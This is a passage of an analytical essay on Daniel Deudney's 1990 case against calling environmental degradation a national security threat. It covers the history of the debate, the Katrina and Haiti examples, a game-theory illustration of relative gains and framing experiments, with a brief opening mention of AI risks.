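# The Case Against Linking Environmental Degradation to National Security, and Whether It Applies to AI

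## How environmental harm came to be called a threat to national security

In December 1990 the American political scientist Daniel Deudney published "The Case Against Linking Environmental Degradation and National Security" in the international relations journal *Millennium*. For more than a decade, some writers, most of them worried about the environment, had urged governments to treat deforestation, soil erosion and a warming climate as threats to the nation as serious as hostile armies. Deudney shared their concern but argued against this, because he thought environmental harm was a different kind of problem from war and that calling it a security problem would probably make it harder to solve.

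People now raise the same argument about artificial intelligence because governments have begun to discuss AI in terms of national security, while its risks have several sources. These are accidents (systems that do unintended harm), misuse (people who use them to do harm) and rivalry (competition that pushes developers or states to accept danger). Accidents look much like pollution and rivalry looks like an arms race, so it matters which of Deudney's reasons apply to AI.

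### The Cold War meaning of national security

Deudney used "national security" to mean the protection of a state and its people from organised violence, chiefly by other states. This definition would have been familiar to most people in Washington. The journalist Walter Lippmann wrote in 1943 that a nation is secure when it does not have to give up its legitimate interests to avoid war and "is able, if challenged, to maintain them by war" (quoted in the reference entry *National security*).

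National security had once had a broader meaning. Lovejoy (1997) writes in *National Security, National Interest, and Sustainability* that just after the Second World War, American officials counted economic stability as a matter of security, and that this thinking lay behind the Marshall Plan, the aid programme that helped rebuild Western Europe. The military standoff with the Soviet Union then displaced this broader meaning, and even civil wars counted mainly as proxy contests between East and West.

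*New Security Thinking* (Florini and Simmons, 1998) connects the narrowing with the success of Realism, a school of international relations that treats states as the actors that matter and war, and preparation for war, as their permanent condition. Specialists called military questions "high politics" and treated trade and the environment as secondary, calling them "low politics" (Geoffrey and David Dabelko, *Environmental Security*, 1995).

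Because of this ranking, the US National Security Council, which advises the president, dealt largely with military issues, and the US government gave development aid largely to gain geopolitical advantage. Florini and Simmons remark that people often confuse "security" with whatever deserves the state's time, attention and money. This confusion gave anyone who thought that governments were neglecting a danger a reason to call it a security issue.

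The oil crises of the 1970s challenged the narrow meaning of national security by showing that a country with a very large army could still be short of fuel. Hough (2026) notes in *Securitizing the Environment in Human Terms* that in 1980 President Jimmy Carter announced that the United States might use force to secure its oil imports from the Middle East. Resources had become a national security concern in a fairly traditional sense, as something to fight over. The writers who wanted to widen the concept wanted it to cover more than conflict over resources.

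### The proposals to widen it, 1977 to 1989

Lester Brown was the first to call environmental harm a threat to national security. In October 1977 the Worldwatch Institute, a Washington research group he had founded, published his short paper *Redefining National Security*. Brown argued that dwindling oil, exhausted soils and fisheries, and a changing climate could undermine a country as surely as an army could. He hoped governments would weigh their military budgets against what they spent on these other dangers.

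Richard Ullman, a professor of international affairs at Princeton, took the idea to a more sceptical audience in 1983, in the journal *International Security*. Ullman's complaint was about opportunity cost: a government that watches only for military threats may neglect dangers that could hurt it more. The article offered a new definition, which became the standard reference. An action or sequence of events threatens national security, on this definition, if it meets either of two conditions:

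- it threatens, "drastically and over a relatively brief span of time", to lower the quality of life of a state's inhabitants; or
- it threatens "significantly to narrow the range of policy choices" open to the state's government, or to persons, groups and corporations within the state.

Neither condition requires an enemy or violence, so a severe earthquake qualifies as well as an invasion. The first condition covers only drastic harm over a brief period, which excludes a century of slow soil loss. Such a decline would have to qualify under the second condition, by leaving a government with fewer and worse options. Ullman's list of dangers included scarcity caused by population growth and rising living standards, the growth of cities in poor countries with fragile governments, and pressure for migration. Florini and Simmons report that Ullman wanted these dangers to receive attention and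 resources on something like the scale given to the military.

By 1995 Ullman had second thoughts about the 1983 definition. In a passage that Florini and Simmons quote, Ullman wrote that if "national security" covers every serious and urgent threat, people will need another term to talk about foreign armies. Ullman now thought that environmental degradation and urban violence belonged under "well being", and that applying the security label where a state's "organs of violence" would have no part in the solution achieved "nothing except obfuscation". This retraction makes the 1983 definition harder to cite as settled, though it does not show that the definition was wrong. It also brought Ullman close to the position that Deudney had taken five years earlier.

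Jessica Tuchman Mathews reached the largest audience, with an article called *Redefining Security* in the spring 1989 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. Mathews had served on the staff of the National Security Council and was then working at the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation. The concept of national security had expanded in the 1970s to include international economics, as Americans learned how much their economy depended on decisions made in other countries. Mathews (1989) argued that it should now expand again to include "resource, environmental and demographic issues".

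*Reading Old Magazines* (2009), from the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), sets out the chain of causes behind this reasoning. Deforestation leads to the loss of species and to poorer soil, poorer soil reduces harvests, and poor harvests lead to economic and then political instability. Besides these local effects, Mathews argued that global changes, above all in the climate, could unsettle relations between states much as a rising power or the spread of nuclear weapons does. Her remedies were mostly civilian. She asked the United States to measure national economic health in ways that account for nature, use broader models of economic risk, lead international environmental negotiations, and press for institutional change at the State Department and the United Nations. These proposals give the army no obvious task, which is relevant to Deudney's warnings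 about militarism.

Norman Myers, a British environmental scientist, published "Environment and Security" in the journal *Foreign Policy* in the same season. The Dabelkos cite him for cases such as the 1969 "Soccer War" between El Salvador and Honduras, which broke out after Honduras tried to send back Salvadorans who had crossed the border in search of farmland. Myers put the wider idea most plainly in 1993, when he wrote that security "applies most at the level of the citizen". He defined it as protection from injury together with access to water, food, shelter, health and employment, and he hoped that nations would come to put the sum of these needs near the centre of their thinking about security. This definition makes security mainly about keeping citizens safe, which is a larger change than adding to the list of dangers to the state.

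These writers could have made the same recommendations without the word "security". According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?*, the political scientist Marc Levy said bluntly that they used it "to whip up greater support" for environmental protection. That is probably true, but it is a little unfair to Myers, who also used the label to express a view about what states are for. Some security professionals also had a reason to adopt the idea, because the Cold War was ending and they needed new subjects. In a 1995 essay, the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver observed that security establishments which had distrusted talk of "nonmilitary aspects of security" in the 1980s embraced it after 1989, partly to stay relevant.

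### Deudney's case against the link

Deudney was then a Hewlett Fellow at Princeton. The *Millennium* article ran to sixteen pages. A shorter version, *Environment and Security: Muddled Thinking* (1991), appeared in April 1991 in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine on nuclear weapons and other dangers of science with a wider readership than any academic journal. In this version, Deudney criticized several people by name: Brown, Ullman and Mathews; Michael Renner, also of Worldwatch; Hal Harvey, who had coined the phrase "natural security"; and Senator Al Gore, who had proposed a "strategic environment initiative". Deudney noted that Congress had already begun to fund such ideas.

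Deudney had no quarrel with new political language as such, and pointed out that the growth of democracy and the end of slavery had each brought shifts in vocabulary. Nor did Deudney deny every connection between war and nature. Armies had defoliated forests in Vietnam, weapons factories had left radioactive waste, and access to fuels and ores had helped states to wage war. The objection was to one particular linkage, and it rested on three claims, which the *Millennium* article states on its first page:

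1. **The problems are unlike.** National security has traditionally been concerned with violence between states, which has little in common with environmental problems or with their solutions. (Deudney compares the two in the kind of threat, its source and scope, the degree of intention behind it, and the organisations suited to deal with it.)
2. **The rhetoric is harmful.** Environmentalists who try to harness the emotional power of nationalism may defeat their own purpose, because they weaken the sense of belonging to one world on which environmental cooperation depends.
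3. **The predicted wars are unlikely.** Environmental degradation will seldom cause states to go to war with one another.

These claims can fail separately. If the third were false and droughts regularly drove states to war, environmental decline would be a cause of exactly the organised violence that Deudney's definition covers, and defence ministries would have good reason to study it. But the second claim might still be true, because patriotic alarm could still be a poor way to get neighbouring countries to clean up a river. Conversely, even if environmental decline never caused a war, showing that the rhetoric does damage would require separate evidence about how people respond to it.

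At one point Deudney linked the second and third claims, writing that the prospects for wars over resources and pollution "are not great" but could rise if national-security thinking became as common as some environmentalists hoped. A government that expects to fight over water may prepare to do so, and its neighbours will notice. Deudney also allowed that, in a world of some 169 independent states and many kinds of environmental problem, any generalisation would have important exceptions. The third claim is therefore about what usually happens, so a single counterexample does not refute it.

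Deudney's article also proposes an alternative, which summaries often leave out. He thought that environmentalists who borrowed the language of national security were strengthening the nation-state, an institution they ought to question. Few environmental problems stop at a border, and the people who cause a harm often live in the same country as the people who suffer it. Ecological decay, he argued, therefore "challenges the utility of thinking in national terms". He wanted environmentalists to say so openly and to dispute the nation-state's privileged place in world politics. For motivation, they could draw on values already present in environmental awareness, including health, beauty, the worth of property and concern for future generations. Deudney believed that this "green" sensibility had a strong claim to become the "master metaphor for an emerging post-industrial civilization".

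This part of the argument is the most ambitious and the least supported. In the *Bulletin* version Deudney calls these values powerful motives but does not compare their strength with that of fear of an enemy, the motive the other side hoped to use. Deudney's diagnosis of the nation-state was close to that of Mathews, who had written that environmental strains were beginning to "break down the sacred boundaries of national sovereignty". Mathews concluded that the meaning of security should change to suit the new conditions, but Deudney thought the word was too closely tied to war for that to work. The Dabelkos judged that the two camps wanted much the same results and disagreed mainly about means.

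Deudney's article soon became the standard citation for doubters. Homer-Dixon's *On the Threshold* (1991), a study of environmental change as a cause of conflict, cites Mathews, Myers and Renner, then refers readers to Deudney for the sceptical view.

### Securitization and related terms

Much of the later debate uses terms that Deudney did not have. They come largely from Wæver's 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*, which cites Deudney with approval. Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts exceptional measures against it. Desecuritization means moving an issue out of emergency treatment and back into ordinary politics. The referent object is whatever the speaker says needs protection, whether a state, a people, humanity or an ecosystem.

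For example, suppose a head teacher tells parents that drugs are putting pupils' lives at risk, and the parents therefore agree to unannounced searches of every bag. The head teacher has securitized drugs, with the pupils as the referent object. If the school later ends the searches and leaves the matter to the nurse, health lessons and the usual rules, it has desecuritized the issue. The drugs may be as dangerous as before, but the kind of response people will accept has changed.

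The term "environmental security" covers any attempt to treat environmental harm as a security matter. Its meaning depends on the referent object, the thing to be protected. Hough distinguishes writers who want to protect the state from environmental change, writers who want to protect people, and writers who want to protect the environment itself. Deudney's 1990 article concerns the state. Deudney and the critics later disagreed mainly about how much of the article also applies to protecting people or the environment.

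## Four differences between environmental harm and military threats

Deudney accepted that calling environmental harm a security threat could be useful if the harm resembled the threat of violence, presumably because governments could then apply what they know about one to the other. He denied the resemblance because of four differences. These vary in strength, and the difference in type depends on the other three.

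### The type of threat

Violence and environmental decline can both kill people and make life worse for those who survive. Deudney argued that this does not make them the same type of threat, because disease, ageing and accidents also kill people every day and no one regards them as matters of security. When a hurricane or an earthquake causes great damage, people usually call it a natural disaster, not a threat to national security. If "security" covered everything that lowers human well-being, it would include the work of cancer specialists and road engineers, and Deudney warned that the term would lose "any analytical usefulness".

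Ullman's wider definition is a good test of this warning. Its condition that the harm be drastic and happen over a brief period holds up fairly well. The condition lets in earthquakes, hurricanes and severe epidemics, which may be an odd place to draw the line, but it excludes a good deal, including ageing, ordinary illness and car crashes, because they kill steadily.

The condition about narrowing the choices open to a government, or to persons, groups and corporations, excludes much less. A rise in interest rates can narrow those choices significantly, and so can a trade treaty, a court ruling or a competitor's better product. Slow environmental decline, which environmentalists most wanted to include, qualifies only under this condition. I doubt that anyone could make Ullman's definition reasonably strict and still have it cover soil erosion. Deudney's warning therefore holds for the part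 of the definition that matters most to the environment.

Some critics object that the narrow meaning ignores the larger danger. Hough puts annual deaths at more than 10 million from pollution and about 60,000 from war and terrorism. The war figure is low for recent years, but pollution would still kill far more people if it were several times higher. If security is about staying alive, it seems strange to reserve the word for the smaller risk. Deudney's own reasoning gives the objection more weight. He called security from violence a primal need because people who lose their lives cannot enjoy any other good, and this is equally true of people who die from breathing smoke.

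The best answer is that the size of a danger and its type are separate questions. Cancer kills far more people than burglars do, but that doesn't make treating it a job for the police. Deudney can grant that pollution is the greater danger and still hold that it is a different type of danger. He then needs something other than the number of deaths to distinguish the types, and the obvious candidates are who causes the harm, whether they intend it, and who can stop it. If those differences disappeared, the distinction would be only a habit of speech, which Ullman was entitled to propose changing.

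Writers also often confuse the environment with natural resources, which makes environmental problems look more like military threats than they are. Barnett (2000), in *Destabilizing the Environment-Conflict Thesis*, offers a rule of thumb for separating the two. If a market can put a price on something scarce, and people can find a substitute when the price rises, the problem is mainly economic. Environmental problems are the effects that nobody can price or replace, such as cancers caused by pollutants, the loss of species and the consequences of climate change. The long history of military involvement with oil and minerals is therefore little guide to what armies could do for a vanishing species. Barnett admits that water and soil do not fit the rule, since both have economic and ecological functions.

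### Where the harm comes from and whom it reaches

National security, as Deudney uses the term, assumes that danger comes mostly from outside the country. He thinks environmental harm fits this assumption poorly because it often spreads regardless of borders and because polluters and victims often live in the same country.

These statements can both be true because they describe two common patterns. Fertiliser from a farm may poison the wells of the next village while the same thing happens separately in fifty other countries. Smoke from a power station may drift over a border after passing over the homes of the people who use the electricity. Deudney mentions deforestation, which North Americans had carried out on their own continent for centuries. If this is the usual pattern, guarding the border does little good, because most of the people who need to change their behaviour are fellow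 citizens.

Barnett's account of the world economy seriously challenges this. He argues that industrialised countries take part in a global division of labour, which brings with it a global division of environmental damage. A rich country can keep its rivers clean by buying goods from places where factories pollute the rivers. The consumers who benefit then live in different countries from the people who suffer, and the harm regularly passes from richer countries to poorer ones. Barnett adds that "environmental security", as rich countries practise it, can amount to moving the damage elsewhere.

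Low-lying island states are an even harder case for Deudney's argument. Hough lists the Maldives, Kiribati, Tuvalu and the Marshall Islands among the countries that rising seas may submerge. These countries emit almost none of the gases that warm the planet, so the danger comes from abroad. It also threatens the existence of the state. It therefore meets nearly all the requirements of a traditional national security threat, lacking only violence.

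Deudney's discussion of pollution that crosses borders offers a partial answer. He wrote that an activity that harms the neighbours usually harms people at home as well, which creates complicated sets of winners and losers on both sides. A factory that makes goods for export has a local owner, local workers and perhaps a local government that wanted it there. The people downstream may find allies among consumers abroad and opponents in their own capital. Military alliances rarely divide people this way. The answer does not work for Tuvalu, where hardly anyone is on the winning side, but the logic of national defence does not apply there anyway, mainly because an army could not protect the country from the sea rather than because of where the harm comes from.

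Using scope to separate the two problems has another weakness. In a civil war, too, those who do the harm and those who suffer it live in the same country, and few people would say that civil war is unrelated to security. Deudney's contrast works best when the comparison is with war between states, which was the main concern of American strategists in 1990.

### Harm that people foresee but do not aim at

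Deudney regarded threats of violence as highly intentional. Organisations mobilise, buy weapons and wage wars with fairly definite aims. Environmental harm is mostly a side effect of other activities, and "no one really sets out to harm the environment". He allowed one limited exception, for armies that deliberately damage nature as a way of fighting. If he is right, many of the usual ways of dealing with a military enemy, such as threatening to retaliate or offering terms to end a war, would not work against environmental problems such as drought.

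Environmental harm was easier to call unintentional in 1991 than it is now. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, and the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since then. If a driver ignores repeated warnings about a lorry's failing brakes and hits a pedestrian, he did not intend the harm, but few people would call it a pure accident. American criminal law distinguishes harm done purposely, knowingly and recklessly, and continued emissions seem to fall somewhere between the last two.

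Hough gives a more pointed example, the "conscious acceleration of deforestation" in Brazil under President Jair Bolsonaro. He also cites the writer Rob Nixon, who popularised the phrase "slow violence" for damage that builds up gradually and out of sight. This is a different objection to Deudney's contrast, since it widens the meaning of violence instead of the meaning of security.

I think this objection is right about the word "unintentional", but the contrast behind the word still holds. Even people who clear a forest knowing the consequences generally want pasture, timber or votes, and would be content to get them without the damage. An attacker, by contrast, wants the damage itself or the surrender it will bring.

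It is fair to ask why a defender should care whether harm is intended. A family is just as homeless whether a flood or a bomb destroyed its house, and Ullman's definition doesn't include intention. A government that wanted only to count its losses could ignore it.

But intention affects which defences work. An enemy will study a country's defences, find the weak point and attack there, so armies have good reason to keep their plans secret and to keep changing them. A sea wall needs no such secrecy, because the sea does not adapt to its design. Someone who pollutes to make electricity will often accept a cleaner method if it costs no more, so taxes, subsidies and technical standards have a good chance of reducing pollution, though they would do little to stop an invasion.

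Some polluters behave like opponents. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted fitting millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during it. Regulators have reason to keep some of their methods secret from such a company. War is also less deliberate than Deudney suggests, since states have armed out of fear and drifted into conflicts that none of them wanted. So the difference in intent is one of degree. For a defender, whether the source of a harm adapts to the defence matters more than whether somebody intended the harm.

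### Soldiers, farmers and builders

The difference in organisations matters most in practice. Citizens usually leave national security to organisations far removed from ordinary life. Deudney describes armed forces as secretive, centralised and extremely hierarchical. They use expensive, specialised technology and train their members to kill and destroy. Environmental protection involves almost everybody, because it requires changes in how people build houses, farm, treat waste, design factories and plan land use. Its professional ethic is stewardship, meaning careful cultivation and protection.

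If this is correct, calling the environment a security matter could give the work to people with the wrong training and encourage everyone else to think that somebody is taking care of it. Citizens can leave coastal defence to the navy, but insulating a million houses requires the cooperation of the people who live in them.

Calling environmental harm a national security issue does not automatically put soldiers in charge. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposed the idea, listed the Environmental Protection Agency alongside the Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency among the bodies that took up "environmental security" after the Cold War. Armed forces also own equipment that environmental work needs, such as satellites that can measure forests. Deudney mentions a $200 million proposal, adopted by Congress, to use military facilities for environmental monitoring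 and research.

The critics' best example is disaster relief. In September 2005, just after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, the Washington Monthly commentary *what went wrong 2* (2005) pointed out that a major terrorist attack on an American city and a major hurricane would create largely the same needs: food, medicine, public order, evacuation and temporary shelter. An agency well prepared for one should therefore be able to cope with the other.

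### The supplies sent after Hurricane Katrina

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States put its disaster agency, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), inside a new Department of Homeland Security. Hough uses Hurricane Katrina to show the harm such a focus on security can do. He writes that much of FEMA's first batch of relief supplies was meant for the aftermath of a chemical terrorist attack. The congressional investigations do not support this claim, which would otherwise illustrate Deudney's point well. The trucks that FEMA had waiting at Camp Beauregard in Louisiana before the storm held water, ice, ready-to-eat meals and tarpaulins.

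The closest thing to Hough's story appears in *A Failure of Initiative*, the 2006 report of the House select committee that investigated the disaster. The passage concerns the Strategic National Stockpile, a reserve of medicines and equipment controlled by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The stockpile included ready-made "Push Packs" designed for a biological attack, each of which weighed almost 50 tons and cost about $6 million. Mississippi was the only state to request one, and it arrived on 2 September, four days after the storm passed through. Some of the contents went unused because they were irrelevant to the medical needs of people displaced by a hurricane. The CDC then told officials that they could order particular items without taking a whole pack.

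So there was a mismatch, but it involved a different agency, a different kind of attack and only one delivery. The stockpile sent mostly ordinary medicine. *Stockpile Responses*, a page from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, lists over 130,000 vaccines, 30,000 vials of insulin, pain medicines, rehydration fluids and 3,500 beds for temporary medical shelters.

The more serious complaint was that supplies came late. According to *Medical Assistance*, a chapter of the Senate's report on Katrina, Louisiana asked for help from the stockpile shortly after the storm but did not get it promptly. The state's medical director, Jimmy Guidry, signed for $5 million of equipment from a private vendor without having the money to pay for it.

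There is better evidence that the emphasis on terrorism had weakened the medical teams. In 2003 the government moved the National Disaster Medical System, a network of volunteer doctors, nurses and other professionals, from the health department to Homeland Security. *The Decline of the National Disaster Medical System* (2005), a report by the minority staff of the House Committee on Government Reform, found that the system's annual budget then stayed at $34 million, of which $20 million went to other purposes. In 2005 that $20 million went to "Enhancing Biodefense", mainly planning for extra hospital capacity. The system also lost two-thirds of its staff. One official complained that almost everyone at Homeland Security came from law enforcement and that nobody there understood medical work.

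The investigators worked for Democratic members of Congress, who had an interest in blaming a Republican administration, but they relied heavily on the government's own internal reports. Their account also shows that the system was in trouble before the move. A 2002 review found only 29 teams in working order, though officials had estimated 70. Confusion about who was in charge made things worse. *Medical Catastrophe* (Government Executive, 2005) described how, under the national plan, a state would ask FEMA for medical help, FEMA would ask the health department, and the health department would ask FEMA to send the teams. Such bad administration would have hurt the response to any disaster, including a terrorist attack.

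Events at the New Orleans airport after Hurricane Katrina are awkward for Deudney, because the patients there needed a centralised, hierarchical organisation with expensive equipment. Miller, McNamara and Jui (2005), who led a medical team from Oregon, report in *Hurricane Katrina* that FEMA's supply staff left urgent requests unfilled for several days, while the Air Force and a volunteer group met the same requests within 24 hours. According to its commander, a 25-bed Air Force field hospital cared for 2,500 people in two days.

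But Miller and colleagues equally praised the Forest Service, a civilian agency that manages public forests and fights wildfires. Both the Air Force and the Forest Service had experience running large emergencies, so the airport example does not show that the work required soldiers. Soldiers may also be busy elsewhere. A consultant to the health department told Government Executive that any plan built on the Defense Department risks depending on something that will not be available.

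Deudney could also reply that everything at the airport happened after the harm was done. His argument was about restoring and protecting the environment, and making a city safer from floods depends mostly on decisions made years earlier about where and how strongly people build. Hough similarly argues that better building regulations are likely to save more lives than rescue missions. This seems right to me, though prevention is not entirely civilian. The Army Corps of Engineers, a branch of the US Army with a mostly civilian workforce, had built many of the flood defences that failed in New Orleans.

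### Cholera in Haiti

Hough's other example is the cholera epidemic that began in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake and killed more than 10,000 people by his count. He writes that United Nations troops had rehoused earthquake victims in dwellings with inadequate sanitation because soldiers were doing work that builders should have done.

That account of the cause is doubtful. The better-known explanation is that waste from a UN peacekeepers' camp contaminated a river that people downstream depended on for water. Both explanations are reasons to be careful about sending foreign troops, but they support different conclusions. An epidemic caused by bad housing that soldiers had built would be direct evidence that armies are poor at civilian reconstruction. Bad sewage disposal could have occurred at any large camp of foreign workers, including a civilian one, so the lesson would mainly be about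 sanitation and disease control.

Hough also cites a more general study from 2008 by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. It found that armed forces can bring large numbers of people to a disaster quickly, but that they tend to be expensive and to coordinate badly with humanitarian agencies. The study is probably a safer guide than either Haiti or New Orleans, and it only partly supports Deudney's argument.

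### The armed forces as polluters

Armed forces also damage the environment and would have to change their own activities. Deudney acknowledged this damage but thought that most environmental harm had other causes, and estimates of greenhouse gas emissions support both points. The world's armed forces and the industries that supply them probably account for around 5% of global emissions. This figure is rough, partly because governments do not have to report their military emissions in full.

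Hough, citing a book from 2009, attributes about 5% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions to the United States military alone. That cannot be right if the worldwide estimate is even roughly correct, since it would leave almost nothing for every other military. It is also implausible because the whole of the United States produces roughly an eighth of the world's emissions, so its armed forces would have to be responsible for about two-fifths of the national total.

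Even by the worldwide figure, about 95% of emissions come from power stations, farms, vehicles, factories and homes, where Deudney said the work would have to be done. Because militaries produce emissions too, a defence ministry in charge of climate policy would have to regulate itself, and its habits of secrecy would make it hard for others to check the results.

### Which differences could change

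The difference in type is largely a matter of definition. No discovery about pollution could prove that it is or is not a security threat, because people decide what "security threat" means and can judge that decision only by whether it helps them think and act.

The difference in scope depends on how much environmental harm crosses borders, which can change. Deudney described polluters and their victims as living in the same country. Climate change and long supply chains have made that description less accurate than it was for problems like a polluted river.

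The difference in intention is partly a matter of definition and partly a matter of fact. Whether "unintentional" includes harm that people foresee depends on how we define the word. But it is a fact that people either aim to cause the harm or don't, and this would change if states began to use floods or droughts as weapons.

Governments can also change organisations deliberately. After Katrina, a CDC official suggested making Push Packs for emergencies other than biological attacks, and the trade publication Domestic Preparedness credits the hurricanes of 2005 with establishing the stockpile's ability to respond to natural disasters. An army could probably learn to do much more environmental work than it does now. But if it took over decisions about how a whole population farms, builds and heats its homes, it would no longer be an army in the usual sense, so this part of Deudney's contrast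 looks likely to last.

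## What a national security label does to public support and cooperation

People who wanted to call the environment a national security issue mostly cared less about whether it resembled war than about how the public would react. Citizens who believe that their country is under threat pay attention, accept new taxes and put up with hardship. Deudney granted this and called the sense of urgency "enviable". But he thought that other attitudes would come with it, and his second claim, that the rhetoric does harm, has four steps:

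1. The label makes environmental harm feel urgent, because people associate national security with war.
2. The urgency fades, or it pushes governments into hasty programmes that turn out badly.
3. The label also strengthens national feeling, which divides the world into friends and foes.
4. Citizens come to resent foreign pollution more than their own, and countries find it harder to agree on anything.

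The objections about urgency and nationalism are independent of each other. Public alarm could fade without anyone blaming foreigners, and a country could stay hostile to foreign polluters for decades.

### Urgency and crash programmes

Deudney doubted that a whole population could stay alarmed for long. Frightened people want the crisis to end, and if it doesn't, they tire and turn to other things. He expected "a cycle of arousal and somnolence". Such a cycle is a poor basis for maintaining sewage works or replacing a country's boilers, because both take decades of steady effort.

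Deudney also thought that governments in a hurry often choose badly. His example was the energy crisis of the 1970s, which President Carter had called "the moral equivalent of war". The bad results he listed were a synthetic fuels programme, an "energy mobilization board" and a very complicated system of price controls.

The synthetic fuels programme fits his argument best. In 1980 Congress created a corporation to subsidise substitutes for oil and gas, made largely from coal and shale. The target was to produce the equivalent of 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987. Oil prices then fell, few of the projects made commercial sense, and Congress closed the corporation after about six years, far short of its target. Meeting the target might have been worse for the environment, because making liquid fuel from coal and burning it usually releases much more carbon dioxide than using ordinary oil.

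The other two examples are weaker. Congress voted down the energy mobilization board in 1980, so it could not have done any harm. President Nixon introduced price controls in 1971 to fight inflation, two years before the Arab oil embargo, although Congress extended the controls on oil after the crisis began.

The same crisis also produced policies that lasted. In 1975 Congress passed fuel-economy standards for cars, and ten years later the average new American car went well over 50 percent farther on a gallon. Deudney's warning therefore seems right for efforts that depend on continuing public enthusiasm, but it applies less to laws, which can keep working after most people have forgotten why they wanted them.

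### National feeling and foreign pollution

Deudney begins his objection to nationalism with the history of nations. He quotes the historian Michael Howard, who thought that a nation's most memorable experiences are usually its conflicts with other nations, and that it is very difficult to create national feeling without a war. If this is right, an appeal to the nation will probably remind people of its enemies.

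But most polluters are fellow citizens, so the enemy, Deudney wrote, is "we", not "they". He imagined Americans worrying much more about deforestation in Brazil than about the forests they had cleared at home. They would then neglect the forests they could most easily restore, and Brazil would have less reason to cooperate with them. At the extreme, he thought, a government that saw a neighbour's environmental decline as a security threat might use it as a reason to intervene.

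A similar quarrel took place in 2019, when fires spread through the Amazon. President Emmanuel Macron of France called the fires an international crisis, and President Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil accused him of a colonialist attitude. But Macron had spoken mainly about the planet as a shared home, not about French national security, so foreign criticism can cause this kind of quarrel without a security label.

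Resentment of foreign pollution can also be useful. In the 1980s many Canadians were angry about acid rain from American power stations, and their government pressed Washington for years until the two countries signed an air quality agreement in 1991. Canada had meanwhile set out to cut its own emissions, which made its complaints harder to dismiss. Resentment does the damage Deudney feared when it replaces action at home, or when the other country is a rival whose success people would dislike anyway.

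### A worked example of relative gains

A formula that the American political scientist Joseph Grieco published in 1988 shows how rivalry can ruin an agreement that would benefit both sides. It is not Deudney's own model, but it illustrates the last step of his argument. Grieco wrote a state's satisfaction with an outcome, U, as

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own payoff, W is its rival's payoff, and k measures how much the state cares about the gap between them. If k = 0, the state cares only about its own payoff, and if k = 1, it minds falling a point behind its rival as much as losing a point of its own payoff.

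Suppose two countries share a lake, and each can either limit its pollution or keep polluting (defect). If both limit their pollution, the fish recover and each country gets a payoff of 4. If only one defects, it saves the cost of cleaning up but still has a fairly dirty lake, so it gets 3, while the other pays for the clean-up and gets 0. If both defect, each gets 2. The table gives one country's satisfaction for three values of k.

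| Outcome | V | W | U | k = 0 | k = 0.2 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| This country defects alone | 3 | 0 | 3 + 3k | 3 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Both defect | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The neighbour defects alone | 0 | 3 | −3k | 0 | −0.6 | −1.5 |

When k is 0, mutual restraint is the best outcome for both countries, and neither has a reason to break an agreement the other is keeping. Defecting alone is worth 3 + 3k, which exceeds 4 once k is greater than 1/3. Above that, each government does better by defecting whatever its neighbour does. The lake itself has not changed, but both countries end up with 2 when they could have had 4.

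A smaller increase in k also makes restraint harder to choose, because a country that shows restraint alone now minds being behind as well as being poor. A government should choose restraint only if it thinks the chance that its neighbour will do the same is at least 2/3 + k. This threshold is about 67% when k is 0 and about 87% when k is 0.2, so the two countries need to trust each other more as k rises.

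The security label could also have the effect its supporters wanted, by persuading people that a clean lake is worth more than they had thought. If that raised the payoff from mutual restraint to 5 and left the other payoffs unchanged, k would have to exceed 2/3 before defecting alone became attractive. Whether the label helps or harms cooperation therefore depends on how much it raises concern about the damage and how much it raises concern about the rival.

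The example has two limits. Most environmental treaties involve many countries, and the political scientist Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that relative gains matter much less when more than two countries are involved. Grieco expected k to be higher between adversaries than between allies. A security label would therefore probably do the most harm to agreements between a few countries that already distrust each other.

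### Experiments with a security message

Researchers have mostly studied whether a security message raises concern and support at home. In a typical experiment, they randomly assign people to read different texts about climate change, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups' answers probably comes from the texts.

In *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames*, McCright, Charters and colleagues (2016) tested whether messages about the benefits of cutting emissions work when people also hear from those who deny climate change. In 2014 they recruited 1,591 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon service where people do small online tasks for pay. Each person read one of ten invented news articles. The basic article reported that scientists and others were urging cuts in emissions. Other versions added about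 300 words on how the cuts would benefit national security, the economy or public health, or would fulfill the Christian duty to care for creation. Half of the ten articles also contained a passage denying that humans were causing dangerous climate change.

The security article strengthened people's belief that cutting emissions would help national security. That belief rose by 1.00 point on a seven-point scale, or by 0.66 when the article also contained the denial passage. But the article did not significantly raise support for cutting emissions, which the researchers measured with six other questions. The article about the economy did raise that support.

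The denial passage had a clearer effect. The estimates imply that it lowered support for cutting emissions by about 0.6 points among extremely conservative readers and hardly changed the views of extremely liberal ones. Campaigners who adopt the security label should therefore expect their opponents' messages to have more influence on the people the campaigners most want to persuade.

*How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy* (Singh and Swanson, 2017) reports a similar experiment with 1,053 usable responses. Some participants read a paragraph from the US Department of Defense about climate change and national security. Others read about human rights or environmental science, and a control group read nothing. The control group rated the importance of climate policy at 7.14 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the security group's average was not significantly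 higher.

Republicans who read a text with its official source attached gave ratings about 1.5 to 2 points lower than Republicans in the control group. The largest drop came from the environmental text, which named the National Academy of Sciences as its source, so Republicans were probably reacting to an official warning about climate change, whether or not it mentioned security. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the security label backfires, and its size is uncertain because only about 150 people read each version and only some of them were Republicans.

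An earlier experiment by Teresa Myers and colleagues, published in 2012, compared the emotions that different messages about climate change produced. The public health message made people most hopeful, while the national security message made people angrier, especially those who already doubted or dismissed climate change. Myers and her colleagues suggested that these readers might have been angry with them for making claims about national security, and that a more suitable messenger could do better.

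### Generals and soldiers as messengers

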